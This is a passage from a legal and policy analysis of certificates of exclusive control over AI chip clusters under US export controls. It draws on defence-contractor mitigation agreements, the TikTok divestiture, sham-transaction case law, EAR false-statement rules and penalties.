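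Greenberg Traurig also recommends that hosts obtain certifications from customers about how they will use the site, renew them periodically and reserve a right to audit. Hosts should compare these promises with customers' press announcements, which takes little effort and could work well for catching a subtenant that wants publicity for its new model. Otherwise, the certifications only add another signed statement from the party that would have to admit the sharing. To learn more, a host needs the audit right and someone qualified to audit the tenant's account records.

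The firm gave this advice before the BIS rule of November 2026, which applies to whoever possesses the chips or is responsible for them. A colocation operator arguably possesses its tenants' servers, since it keeps them behind its locked doors. If BIS takes that view, the operator will be answerable for rentals it has no technical means of seeing.

### Foreign-owned defence contractors

The United States has decades of experience separating a company's staff from its owner. Foreigners may own American companies that do classified work if the companies accept restrictions. The rule on eCFR applies if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting a company's management or operations in a way that could expose secrets or harm a classified contract. The rule covers loans, contracts and influence over board appointments as well as shares. The Defense Counterintelligence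 and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the system for the Pentagon.

The restrictions depend on how much power the owner has. In an example from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a board resolution may be enough for a British investor with 10% of the votes and no right to a board seat. The board names the investor and certifies every year that the investor remains shut out of classified information. A Danish company with 25% of the votes and a right to a seat would need a security control agreement, which puts at least one independent American on the board.

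If the foreign owner controls the company, the government usually chooses between two stricter models:

| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes the owner's shares | The owner | Three American proxy holders |
| The owner's voice on the board | One or two directors, always a minority | None |
| What the owner still decides | Business matters, under the eyes of three outside directors | Sale of major assets, pledges, mergers, dissolution and bankruptcy |
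| Access to the most secret information | May require a finding that it serves the national interest | No extra limit |
| Routine business visits by the owner | Allowed, with advance notice | None |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Outside directors and proxy holders must be US citizens who live in the United States and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the owner. They form a government security committee with the company's own security-cleared directors. The committee's chairman must agree before management appoints or replaces the facility security officer, the employee who handles day-to-day security.

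Several written plans describe the separation in terms an inspector can check. The technology control plan covers badges, escorts and separate work areas for people who aren't allowed to see certain information. The electronic communications plan has to address firewalls, email servers and remote administration. It also covers telephone and video calls and includes a diagram showing which networks the company shares with its owner. According to DCSA, the company must submit this plan within 45 days of signing the agreement. An affiliated operations plan lists the services that the company and its owner provide to each other. Under the facilities location plan, the company generally can't share an address with its owner.

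Most of this would suit an AI cluster. When asked who can administer the network remotely, A would have to name the outside firm that has its passwords. It would also have to list any computing time it gives its parent as a service between affiliates. The plans wouldn't expose sharing that both companies conceal, but the signer would have to describe the arrangement in much more detail than "exclusive control" does.

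The committee's chairman also gives the government an annual report, which must describe how the company carried out the agreement, any breach (deliberate or not), and any change in ownership or senior managers. Officials meet the committee at least once a year to discuss it. BIS's certificate of January 2026 has no comparable timetable.

### How the separation worked in practice

GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) is the most detailed study of how such agreements work inside companies. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, examined 13 of the 54 companies then under these agreements, and a fourteenth that had its own arrangement. It did not try to establish whether secrets had leaked. The findings are 30 years old and predate the present rule, but they concern the behaviour of directors and employees, which has probably changed less than the rules.

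At most of the companies, the independent Americans on the board did little. They earned between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, typically for attending four meetings. When government officials suggested that they monitor the company more closely, some refused because they had held important positions and considered such detailed oversight beneath their role. At one company under a proxy agreement, the board hadn't met in person for four years. The foreign parent had chosen the chief executive, and the proxy holders confirmed its choice after asking the parent about his background.

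Under a proxy agreement, another foreign parent was allowed only to collect the benefits of owning its American company, which three Americans controlled on paper. The parent still regularly reviewed the company's budget and strategy, rejected a strategic plan at least once and demanded more collaboration. It also directed the company's staff to work on its own attempt to buy an aerospace firm more than ten times the company's size.

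The owner's people also visited often. One company recorded 236 visits in a year, lasting about seven days on average. If each visitor came alone, that means four to five were there on an average day. Most reports on such contacts gave only the names and the title of the programme discussed. GAO considered such contacts a particular risk among engineers, because they know the technology and the board mostly doesn't.

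Exceptions also weakened the agreements. Companies under special security agreements were not supposed to handle the most secret contracts, but at least 12 of 33 had permission to do so. The Defense Department accepted most of GAO's report, but said the visits were consistent with the law and disputed that the directors had done so little.

The current rule addresses some of these weaknesses. It requires outside directors to be as independent as proxy holders, which the old regulation did not expressly do, and it gives the committee authority over the security officer. But a rule can't make directors curious, so an AI authority that copied the model should require specific acts from them, such as interviewing a sample of engineers each year, as GAO recommended, instead of relying on a general duty to oversee.

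### TikTok and the ban on any operational relationship

Congress set a stricter test for the video app TikTok. An April 2024 law bars app stores and hosting companies from serving an app under the control of a "foreign adversary" unless its owners sell it in a "qualified divestiture". According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the President must determine that after the sale the adversary would neither control the app nor have any operational relationship with it. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* reports that this rules out cooperation with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, on the recommendation algorithm or data sharing.

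A defence contractor may work with its foreign owner if it documents the dealings and the government approves them. Read literally, the TikTok law forbids such dealings, so it covers cooperation that would not appear in a share register.

In January 2026, a joint venture took over TikTok's American app. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each, and other investors hold about 35%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. The venture's chief executive and security chief both came from TikTok's old organisation, and TikTok's own chief executive, Shou Chew, is one of the venture's seven directors. Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026) lists the promised safeguards, including storing American users' data with Oracle, retraining the algorithm on that data alone, and outside security audits.

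President Trump had approved the plan as a qualified divestiture four months before the venture existed, in an executive order of 25 September 2025 recorded by Global Trade Alert. Because Congress had left the decision to the President, his determination was enough for the deal to meet the test. Members of both parties were less satisfied. *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*, in The Business Times, reports that the Republican John Moolenaar asked whether China still has influence over the algorithm, and that the Democratic senator Ed Markey complained that the White House had given virtually no details.

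The algorithm is the main reason for doubt. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, write that ByteDance apparently still owns it and licenses it to the venture. The licence might forbid the venture from removing controls that Chinese law requires, and retraining on American data might not remove bias already built in. They want the venture to publish the licence terms and let outside researchers test the app. Any licence would also keep the venture in a continuing relationship with ByteDance.

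Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) summarises an investigation that Politico published on 9 October 2026. Politico reported that TikTok's American employees still work regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features, moderation and the detection of dangerous content, and still use ByteDance's messaging service, Lark. Politico presented no evidence that the Chinese authorities see American users' data or control what the app recommends. TikTok says it maintains specific protections for both the data and the recommendations.

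ByteDance also kept TikTok's e-commerce and advertising businesses. etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reports that the head of American shop operations answers to ByteDance's e-commerce chief and that six of his seven category managers previously worked in China. TikTok replies that the shop's leadership has hardly changed in over a year. The managers' careers are weak evidence of ByteDance's control, because where someone used to work doesn't establish who gives them orders now. The reporting line is much stronger evidence, but ByteDance is open about having kept this business.

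The licence, the shared work and the shop inside the app are hard to reconcile with a ban on *any* operational relationship. They fit better with the narrower aim of keeping ByteDance away from American data and the algorithm's settings, if the safeguards work. A certificate that bans all contact is easy to write, but if the product depends on cooperation, the signer will probably breach it soon. A certificate that lists the permitted contacts, with a named person responsible for each, gives an auditor something to compare with the records.

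In July 2026, government lawyers concluded that the administration can use TikTok again. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridicules their reading of the word "owned". Ownership would not settle whether the companies still operate together. The House committee on China scheduled a public session with TikTok for 15 December 2026, according to Kommersant's *The Information*. TikTok's American security chief had been due to appear at a similar session in August, but the company withdrew.

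### When a larger company hires the team

In another kind of deal, a large company hires most of a developer's leading staff and buys a licence to its technology, but the developer continues to exist. Critics suspect that companies structure deals this way to avoid merger review. The companies answer that people are free to change jobs and that a developer may license its technology to anyone it likes.

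Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It hired two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to press reports. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

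The British CMA decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger it could review, because the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business. It cleared the deal because it expected no substantial harm to competition. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger in substance, but did not review it because the member states that had requested a review withdrew their requests after a court ruling. Germany's competition authority reached a similar view in November 2024, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

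Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models, followed in December 2025. Groq announced a non-exclusive licence and said that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other employees would join Nvidia. Groq said it would remain independent under a new chief executive and keep its cloud service running. Press reports valued the deal at about $20 billion, and Nvidia said it was not acquiring the company. In January 2026, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies use such deals to escape merger review.

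Whether such a deal should count as a merger is a separate question from whether anyone misdescribed it. After the hiring, Microsoft employed the people who had moved, directed their work and received the results, as their new contracts suggested. The companies had announced the hiring themselves, though the authorities disagreed with how they classified the deal.

When one company hires away another's staff, the risk of a false certificate lies mostly with the company they leave. Suppose B hires 150 of A's 200 engineers and licenses A's training software. A can still certify exclusive control over its cluster and its remaining 50 engineers, but not over the software. If the engineers who left keep logging in for three months to hand over their work, B's employees are using A's cluster and the certificate is false. Such a handover has an obvious lawful purpose, and A can keep its certificate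 accurate by naming the people, the tasks and the date their accounts will close.

### Checks on people and sites

An auditor can compare records that different departments or companies keep. No single record establishes who directs the work, and most mismatches have ordinary causes.

| Check | What it can show | A lawful explanation for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll against badge and login records | People who work on the site or cluster but aren't on A's payroll, and employees who never appear | Agency staff and repair technicians; parental leave or work from home |
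| List of administrator accounts | Who is able to open accounts and start jobs | An emergency account for the manufacturer; accounts that only software uses |
| Leases and power contracts | Who may occupy the site and who pays for it | A landlord that buys power for all its tenants; a parent company that guarantees the rent |
| Telephone and message records | How often A's staff are in touch with B | B supplied some of the equipment and repairs it |
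| Unannounced interviews | Who sets the tasks and receives the results | An employee who misunderstands the contracts |
| Protected whistleblowing | Agreements that leave no written trace | A mistake, or a personal grudge |

Suppose A has 200 people on its payroll, but 240 different badges opened its doors last month. Contracts with a staffing agency explain 25 of the extra 40, and contracts with cleaning and repair firms explain another nine. That leaves six people unexplained. The auditor can learn more about them if they also have accounts on the cluster. If A says they are visiting university researchers, it should have an agreement with the university, and any jobs they ran on the cluster should match the project. If they turn out to be B's engineers, A has to explain what they were doing.

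The comparison can also flag an engineer who is on the payroll but hasn't used a badge or logged in since March. The engineer may be ill or may be working at B. The comparison fails if A's own employees run B's jobs, because all the records then match.

The volume of contact is a useful signal, but it doesn't show what was discussed. GAO found from telephone bills that one foreign-owned contractor had made over 550 calls in a month to its owner's country, mainly to the owner, while another had made 47 calls to its owner's country. A high number can be innocent. Technicians at a company that sold and serviced its foreign owner's equipment were in almost continual contact with the owner to get spare parts and advice. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore ask which teams talk to B, because the people who repair the cooling system have different reasons for contact from those who choose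 the training data.

Leases and power contracts are most useful to an auditor when they name an unexpected party. Suppose B pays for 30% of the electricity at A's site. A may have sublet B a separate hall with its own meter and door. The lease would then show the boundary between them, and the auditor could check that A's certified chips are on A's side.

Interviews can show more directly who directs the work. Suppose 12 of 240 workers know that A runs jobs for B. If an auditor picks 20 workers at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 66%. If each worker who knows would admit it only half the time, the chance of hearing about the arrangement falls to about 40%. Choosing people by what they do works better, because somebody has to open the accounts, schedule the jobs and deliver the finished models. An auditor will learn more by interviewing all six administrators than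 by interviewing 20 people at random.

The certificate or contract should give the auditor a right to speak to staff alone. At one contractor in GAO's study, government investigators wanted to interview employees about possible breaches of the proxy agreement. The proxy holders refused to allow this without company supervision, citing their duty to the company. The Pentagon found that the refusal breached the security agreement. A company may still have a fair reason to want a lawyer present, since an employee could reveal trade secrets or incriminate himself. The employee could bring his own lawyer, who doesn't report to management.

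Interviews raise a larger difficulty between rival states because, as Harack and colleagues note, information about what key staff do or where they are can itself be sensitive. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked. A government may refuse to let foreigners question its best AI researchers even if it has kept its promises.

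Whistleblowers can report things an auditor hasn't thought to ask about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims, alongside software records, hardware and audits by people. An employee who sets up accounts for B knows about the arrangement even if every document is in order. The auditor should treat the employee's report as a reason to look at particular records and not as proof, since the employee may have seen a lawful deal without knowing its terms.

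Protecting employees who report problems matters because employers can punish them without admitting it. In one case in GAO's study, a company president overruled a security officer who wanted a new control. The officer went to the outside directors, who adopted the measure and let management believe it was their own idea. A less confident employee might have kept quiet. At another company, the foreign owner dismissed two presidents in a row. The first said he had lost his job for trying to enforce the security agreement. The owner blamed poor business results both times, and the outside directors agreed. They may well have been right, but an employee watching this could not have known, and would have had to consider that before reporting anything.

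## When the law treats an arrangement as a sham

Suppose a whistleblower gives an auditor a side agreement that grants developer B 30% of the hours on developer A's cluster. A's certificate of exclusive control is plainly wrong, but the arrangement probably isn't a sham in the legal sense. Most people would call it one, but in law the word covers documents the parties never meant to follow, and A and B meant to follow all of their side agreement. An authority can still punish A, but mostly under rules about false statements and evasion, which don't require a court to find a sham.

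No court is known to have ruled on a certificate of exclusive control over AI computing. The nearest precedents concern cars, farms, flats and taxes, so any account of how a court would treat A and B is partly guesswork.

### The Snook test

English courts take their definition of a sham from *Snook v London and West Riding Investments Ltd*, a 1967 dispute over a car on hire purchase. The car's user argued that the finance documents were a sham. Lord Justice Diplock defined a sham as acts or documents that the parties intend to give others the appearance of legal rights and obligations different from the real ones. All the parties must share that intention. The user lost because one of the finance companies had taken no part in any pretence.

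A's certificate is not a sham under this test, because it creates no rights between A and B. It only describes facts to an authority, so it is either true or false. The side agreement isn't a sham either, because B actually gets the hours. But if A and B also signed a "technical services agreement" to show to auditors, stating that B pays A for engineering advice and has no access to the cluster, that contract would be a sham because both companies know this is untrue.

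The Court of Appeal's *HM Inspector of Taxes v Hitch & Ors* (2001) shows how a court can find a sham without a confession. The Hitch family owned a farm near Swindon and wanted to sell it for development while paying as little tax as possible. In 1984 they agreed to lease it for 999 years to a Singapore company run by their solicitor, Patrick Taylor, in return for a modest rent and an annuity that might not begin until 2034. A housebuilder took most of the land and paid another of Taylor's companies about £9 million over the following years.

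The annuity never became payable, but Taylor's companies bought three houses for Mr Hitch's daughters and invested in a skiing business at his request. Taylor kept 10% of the money from the land. The family also released parts of the farm from the rent without asking for anything in return. A tax tribunal inferred that the sale proceeds still belonged to the family, that Taylor was their agent and banker, and that nobody had meant the lease to the Singapore company to take effect. A judge overturned the decision, but the Court of Appeal restored it.

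The judge had considered the suspicious facts one at a time and found a possible innocent explanation for each. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal could also consider them together. The tribunal could look beyond the document at how the parties behaved afterwards, and it didn't have to establish the terms of the hidden arrangement. A contract can be a sham even if it is partly carried out, and one part of a document can be a sham while the rest is valid. So even if B did supply A with some engineering advice under the technical services agreement, a court could still disregard the clause that denies B access.

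Under the same judgment, an uncommercial or artificial contract is not a sham if the parties intend it to bind them. Departing from the contract later also does not prove that they never meant it, because they may have agreed to change it. In Estates Gazette's *Hilton v Plustitle Ltd and another*, a landlord had let a flat to a company, and the woman who lived there argued that she was the real tenant. She lost because everyone had knowingly chosen the company as tenant. By the same reasoning, if an operator rents chips to a company that B set up for the purpose, and all three want that company to be the customer, the rental contract is probably not a sham, even if B's engineers do all the work.

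The requirement of a shared intention is hard to apply when one person designs the arrangement and another only administers it. *Unilateral intention and dishonesty in sham trusts* (Graham and Wells, 2026) discusses whether the intention of the person who sets up a trust is enough or the trustees must share it. A similar question would arise if B signed the technical services agreement believing that A had told the authority about the side agreement. B would not have intended to mislead anyone, so the Snook test would probably not be met, even though A's certificate would still be false.

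### Economic substance

American courts can deny a tax benefit without finding any pretence. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted shares held by a company she owned, but a direct transfer would have been taxed as a dividend. She set up a second company, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it six days after its creation so that the shares passed to her. The steps matched the statute's description of a tax-free reorganisation. The US Supreme Court accepted that the second company was real but refused the tax benefit, because the company had no business purpose and existed only to carry the shares to her.

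Gregory meant every step to take effect, so her transaction would probably not have been a sham under the Snook test. The Supreme Court instead asked whether the transaction was the kind Congress had in mind.

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A transaction that fails either test loses its income-tax benefits.

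The bargain between A and B would easily pass the economic substance test in section 7701(o), because B gets about 26.3 million chip-hours a year and A gets help with its running costs. The section concerns income tax anyway, so BIS couldn't use it to punish a false certificate. An authority might borrow the idea and ask whether A is in the same economic position as a company with the cluster to itself. A is not, but the authority doesn't need a doctrine about substance to show that the certificate is false, because A certified that no other developer uses the chips and B uses them.

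### Piercing the corporate veil

A company is legally separate from its owners, who normally don't answer for its debts or duties. Courts occasionally ignore this separation, or "pierce the corporate veil", though English courts very rarely do. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption limited this to cases where a person deliberately evades an existing legal duty or restriction by placing a company he controls between himself and that obligation. American courts apply differing state laws, but they generally ask whether the owner treated the company's money and decisions as his own, and whether respecting the separation would produce fraud or injustice.

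This doctrine doesn't apply in the basic case, because A and B are unrelated companies and neither is a front for the other. It could apply if a court ordered B to stay off A's cluster and B then formed company C to rent the hours instead. The order would already bind B, and C would exist to get round it. If B had formed C for ordinary business two years before the order, an English court would be much less likely to pierce the veil.

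Even with C in place, an authority often doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil. In *Prest*, the Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil of the husband's companies but found that they held several houses on trust for him, so his wife could have the houses anyway. Similarly, a court can find as a fact, from emails and payments, that B directs C's jobs, while still treating C as a separate company. Piercing the veil is even less necessary under export rules that cover "indirect" access or a company's ultimate parent.

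### False statements and evasion

The provisions most likely to apply to A are in BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR. Suppose A's data centre is in Malaysia, and A signed the certificate so that an exporter could get a licence for the chips. Section 764.2(g) prohibits making false or misleading statements or certifications in connection with an export, and concealing material facts. It covers statements made to BIS directly or "indirectly through any other person", so A can't defend itself by saying that it dealt only with the exporter.

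Section 764.2(g) covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it can apply to a certificate in which every line is true. Not all laws on false statements go that far. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans and later said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first. The US Supreme Court held that a law against false statements about such loans doesn't cover a statement that is misleading but true. Under section 764.2(g), if A certified that "no other developer has an account on the cluster" while its own staff ran B's jobs, BIS could argue that the statement broke the rule even though it was accurate.

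The general false-statements statute, 18 USC 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to any branch of the US government about a material matter, or to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The usual maximum is five years in prison. The statute protects the government, so a false certificate that A gives only to a bank would normally raise questions of fraud or breach of contract instead.

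Section 764.2(h) prohibits any transaction or other action taken "with intent to evade" the export rules, an order or a licence. A breach doesn't require a false statement or a pretence about legal rights. BIS could use the section against the Singapore company that runs only jobs ordered by a firm in Beijing, if the parties chose that structure to keep the Beijing firm's name off the list of remote users. BIS would still have to identify the provision they were evading, because arranging a deal so that it actually falls outside a rule is ordinary legal planning.

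For the same reason, B's identity affects the charge. If B is a German company that could lawfully rent the chips openly, A has made a false statement but may not have evaded any restriction, unless its licence forbade other users. If B has its headquarters in Shanghai, A also needs a licence to share the chips. If B's 3,000 chips are H100s, their TPP is about 47 million, roughly four times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

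It is less clear whether the older ban on supplying chips "for" such a company applies. BIS has described a main user as one with more than half of a data centre's computing power, and B has 30%. But Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) describes the test as whether the company is the exclusive or primary user "of the item", and calls it doubtful that operators can still rent whole servers to Chinese customers. If the item is the individual chip, the result depends on how B's 30% is divided, because B is the exclusive user of 3,000 chips if it has them around the clock but is not the primary user of any chip if it has the whole cluster for 7.2 hours a day.

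Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main regulation on trade with Russia, prohibits knowingly and intentionally taking part in activities whose object or effect is to circumvent its bans. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Afrasiabi* (2011), a case about Iran, that such a clause covers conduct that looks lawful but defeats the ban. It also covers anyone who realises that their conduct may have this effect and accepts that. The regulation doesn't cover China, so it would affect A only if it banned what A supplied and B were either Russian or passing the benefit to Russia.

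### Transfers of sanctioned property

The US Treasury uses "sham" more broadly than the English courts. In OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), a sham is a transfer or arrangement by which a sanctioned person hides a continuing interest in property. One example is an oligarch who put his private jet into a trust for his unsanctioned wife and kept flying in it. The wife may well have had genuine rights under that trust, in which case it would not be a sham under the Snook test. OFAC would still treat the jet as the oligarch's because the agency looks at "practical and economic realities".

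OFAC's warning signs include a price that makes no commercial sense, a transfer to a relative or associate, a transfer shortly before or after the owner was sanctioned, and the former owner's continued involvement. OFAC published them on 31 March 2026 and says they lack the force of law.

This guidance does not apply to A and B on the basic facts, because nobody has been sanctioned. Suppose instead that B owned the 10,000 chips and, a week before OFAC sanctioned it, sold them to A for one dollar while keeping 30% of the hours. A's title might be valid under the contract, but OFAC would have good grounds to conclude that B had kept an interest in the cluster. Americans would then need permission to deal with the chips.

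### Changing one fact at a time

The table assumes that A gave the certificate to support a US export licence. "Cover contract" in the second column means the technical services agreement that denies B access.

| What changes | Is there a sham? | Breach of section 764.2(g)? | Crime under 18 USC 1001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only if there is a cover contract | Yes | Yes, if A lied knowingly and willfully |
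| B pays the market price | Same | Yes | Same |
| A discloses the agreement before signing and words the certificate accurately | No | No | No |
| A and B make the agreement after certification | Only if there is a cover contract | Yes, if A doesn't report the change | Not for the original statement, unless A already planned the deal |
| A and B never write the agreement down | Same, but harder to prove | Yes | Same, but harder to prove |

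Paying the market price would change none of the results, but it would remove a court's suspicion that A and B had a further hidden bargain. B's share would cost about $53 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. B actually pays 30% of the running costs, and 30% of the electricity bill is only about $3.4 million at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. Given that gap, a court would wonder what else A was getting, as the tribunal did when the Hitch family gave up rent for nothing.

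In a sanctions case, a fair price also helps the parties, because OFAC regards it as evidence that the old owner really gave up the property. But it hurts A, because A certified that B had received nothing, and a price of $53 million a year is strong evidence that B received a great deal.

Disclosure makes the largest difference if A discloses the agreement before signing the certificate, because BIS then never gets a false impression. A also has to word the certificate to match the agreement. If B's chips are separate, for instance, A could claim exclusive control over only the other 7,000. If A claims all 10,000 and attaches the side agreement, BIS will have two contradictory statements. It could hardly accuse A of concealment, but the certificate would still be wrong. If B is a company that needs a licence for access, disclosure doesn't replace the licence.

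Confessing later helps A much less. A false certificate is a violation from the moment A submits it, and a crime if A lied knowingly and willfully, so a later correction can't undo the violation. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor, but only if the report arrives before BIS or another US agency has learned substantially the same facts elsewhere and begun an inquiry. A may therefore lose this benefit if a whistleblower goes to BIS before A does. For a significant violation, the company must send BIS an initial notification and then normally has 180 days to deliver a full account. Even a timely disclosure doesn't prevent BIS from referring the case to prosecutors.

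If A certified truthfully in January and agreed to share in April, it would have to notify BIS by April, and arguably as soon as its talks with B became serious. Section 764.2(g)(2) treats certifications as "continuing in effect". Anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing, immediately, on receiving information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to realize that a material fact or intention has changed or may change. This duty partly makes up for the lack of a timetable in the January 2026 rule, since an applicant who learns of a new remote user has to correct the list it submitted. But the duty binds only the person who made the statement, and an exporter may never learn of the new user.

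An unwritten agreement has the same legal results as a written one. The definition in *Snook* covers acts as well as documents, and the tribunal in the Hitch case never saw the terms of the real bargain. Investigators would rely on payments, messages, account records and the models that B keeps. The result may differ only if A certified just that no other developer has a *right* to use the chips. That statement may be literally true if B's hours are a favour that A can withdraw at any time, although a certificate that no other developer *uses* the chips would still be false.

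### Substance or wording

Lawyers disagree about how far a court or agency should look past the wording of a rule to what an arrangement achieves, and the results can be hard to predict. In *Gisborne v Burton* (1988), a landlord let a farm to his wife, who sublet it to the farmer, because a subtenant didn't have a tenant's statutory protection. According to Estates Gazette, two of the three Court of Appeal judges accepted that this was not a sham in the Snook sense, but still looked behind the agreements because the scheme was an artificial way round the statute. The third judge would have upheld the landlord's position. Yet in the flat case, the same court let a company letting stand, although it also kept the occupant from being a protected tenant.

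The argument for judging an arrangement by its substance is that people who want to evade a rule study it closely and can keep just below any limit on computing power or ownership. If only the rule's wording counts, the authority must amend it after each new arrangement, and by then the customer has trained its model.

Those who want to rely on the wording answer that a company has to know whether a contract is lawful before signing it. The law firm Davis Polk complains that OFAC's guidance on shams offers no limiting principle and could displace the 50% rule entirely. This objection is harder to answer because OFAC says that no warning sign is decisive, alone or in combination with others. A buyer who can add up ownership percentages still can't predict whether an official will later find that the seller kept an interest.

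In the dispute over rented chips, the argument for relying on the rules' wording is stronger than usual, because operators also had BIS's old advice on computing services. National Law Review reports that when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited China's access to such services. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls its new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. That is a sensible reason to adopt a rule for the future, but an extension by definition adds something the older rules didn't contain.

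American courts are sometimes reluctant to hold companies liable for conduct that came before an agency's new reading of a rule. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of an overtime rule, partly because employers would have faced large liabilities for what they had done before the department announced it. If BIS penalised an operator for rentals made in 2024, the operator could make the same objection.

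None of this helps A. The operator that openly rented chips to a Chinese customer could say that it had planned its business around published advice. A wasn't relying on any reading of the rules when it hid B from the authority. It is therefore fairest to draw the line at concealment. If a company disclosed its arrangement or had no duty to, an authority that dislikes the result should change the rule for the future. A company that hid the facts has much less claim to be judged by the wording of a document it knew to be misleading. The line isn't perfectly sharp, because companies keep most contracts confidential for ordinary reasons, but a signed certificate makes it sharper by specifying what the company must reveal.

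### Remedies

A sham contract is void, so it has no legal effect. If a court voided the technical services agreement between A and B, it would judge their relationship by the real bargain. Someone who relied on the contract in good faith, such as a bank that lent A money against the fees, may still have some protection. The real bargain might not be enforceable either, since courts often refuse to help a party to an illegal agreement, and B could lose hours it had paid for. Voiding the contract is of little use to an export authority, which wants the sharing to stop and has no interest in suing on the contract.

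The definition of the transaction could affect the penalty more than any finding about A's conduct. Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the transaction is the export of all 10,000 chips, the maximum is about $705 million, based on the price of roughly $35,000 a chip implied by prosecutors' figures in the Lui case. If the transaction is only B's first year of hours at the market price, the maximum is about $105 million.

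Sanctions penalties can be just as heavy. In June 2025, OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $215,988,868 for knowingly managing a sanctioned Russian oligarch's investment through his nephew and failing to comply with a subpoena.

Criminal liability requires a willful violation. The maximum under the export statute is 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of $1 million, although a general federal law lets courts raise the fine to as much as twice the gain or loss. A million dollars is less than the price of 30 H100s, so the civil penalty is a greater threat to a large developer, while its managers have more reason to fear prison. Prosecutors can bring such charges, as they did in the Super Micro case, without having to prove a sham. In the EU, member states set the penalties, and a 2024 directive requires them to treat serious sanctions violations, including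 forms of circumvention, as crimes.

Losing access to chips may hurt an AI developer most. BIS can revoke licences and issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from some or all goods under the EAR. A company with 10,000 chips has to replace about 45 a year, and under a broad denial order A couldn't lawfully buy the replacements or next-generation chips. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce can bar a person convicted of certain offences from exporting for up to ten years and revoke licences in which that person has an interest. BIS can also exclude lawyers, accountants, consultants and freight forwarders from representing clients before it, which gives those who help prepare certificates their own reason to be careful.

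Other companies in the same country may also face consequences. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. An honest operator in Malaysia could then lose access to new chips because its government had ignored what A was doing.

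## Who answers for a false certificate

Developer A wrote the false certificate itself, so BIS would have little difficulty holding A liable. But a server builder sold A the chips, perhaps through a distributor, and a bank may have lent the money. Whether these companies also answer for what A did depends mostly on what each knew when it made its sale or loan.

Knowledge matters less for the signer, who may owe a civil penalty even if they honestly believed the certificate was true. The ban on false certifications in section 764.2(g) doesn't mention knowledge, at least in the older copy reproduced in Chan Robles' *Title 15*. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a case under an earlier export statute, a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties without proving knowledge.

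This is hard on an exporter that passes on other people's statements, as applicants under the January 2026 rule often must. BIS's know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, says an exporter may rely on a customer's statements and repeat them in its own filings unless red flags oblige it to verify them. But BIS adds that the guidance doesn't change or interpret the regulations, so an exporter that repeated a lie in good faith has a strong argument against a penalty but isn't exempt.

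### What counts as knowledge

Under section 772.1 of the EAR, a person has knowledge of a circumstance if they are certain of it or aware of "a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as quoted in NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025). BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or willfully avoided learning the facts.

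Suppose a server builder sells 100 servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur, which sends them to Shenzhen. If the buyer told the builder's sales manager that the servers would go to Shenzhen, the manager had actual knowledge. If he noticed that the buyer's "data centre" was a flat above a shop, suspected a front and told his staff not to ask for another address, he deliberately avoided knowledge, and the EAR treat him as having it. If he never looked at the address, although a careful manager would have, he was negligent, but he didn't have knowledge as the EAR define it, because he wasn't aware of a high probability that the servers would be diverted.

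Negligence is harder to separate from knowledge in a large company, where each employee may have seen only one suspicious fact. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay $140 million to resolve a case over exports to China, pleading guilty and settling with BIS. The United States had put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015, but Cadence kept supplying a buyer called Central South CAD Center, whose address closely matched one on the university's campus. Cadence's technical staff had installed hardware at the university, and its finance staff could find no website or credit history for the buyer.

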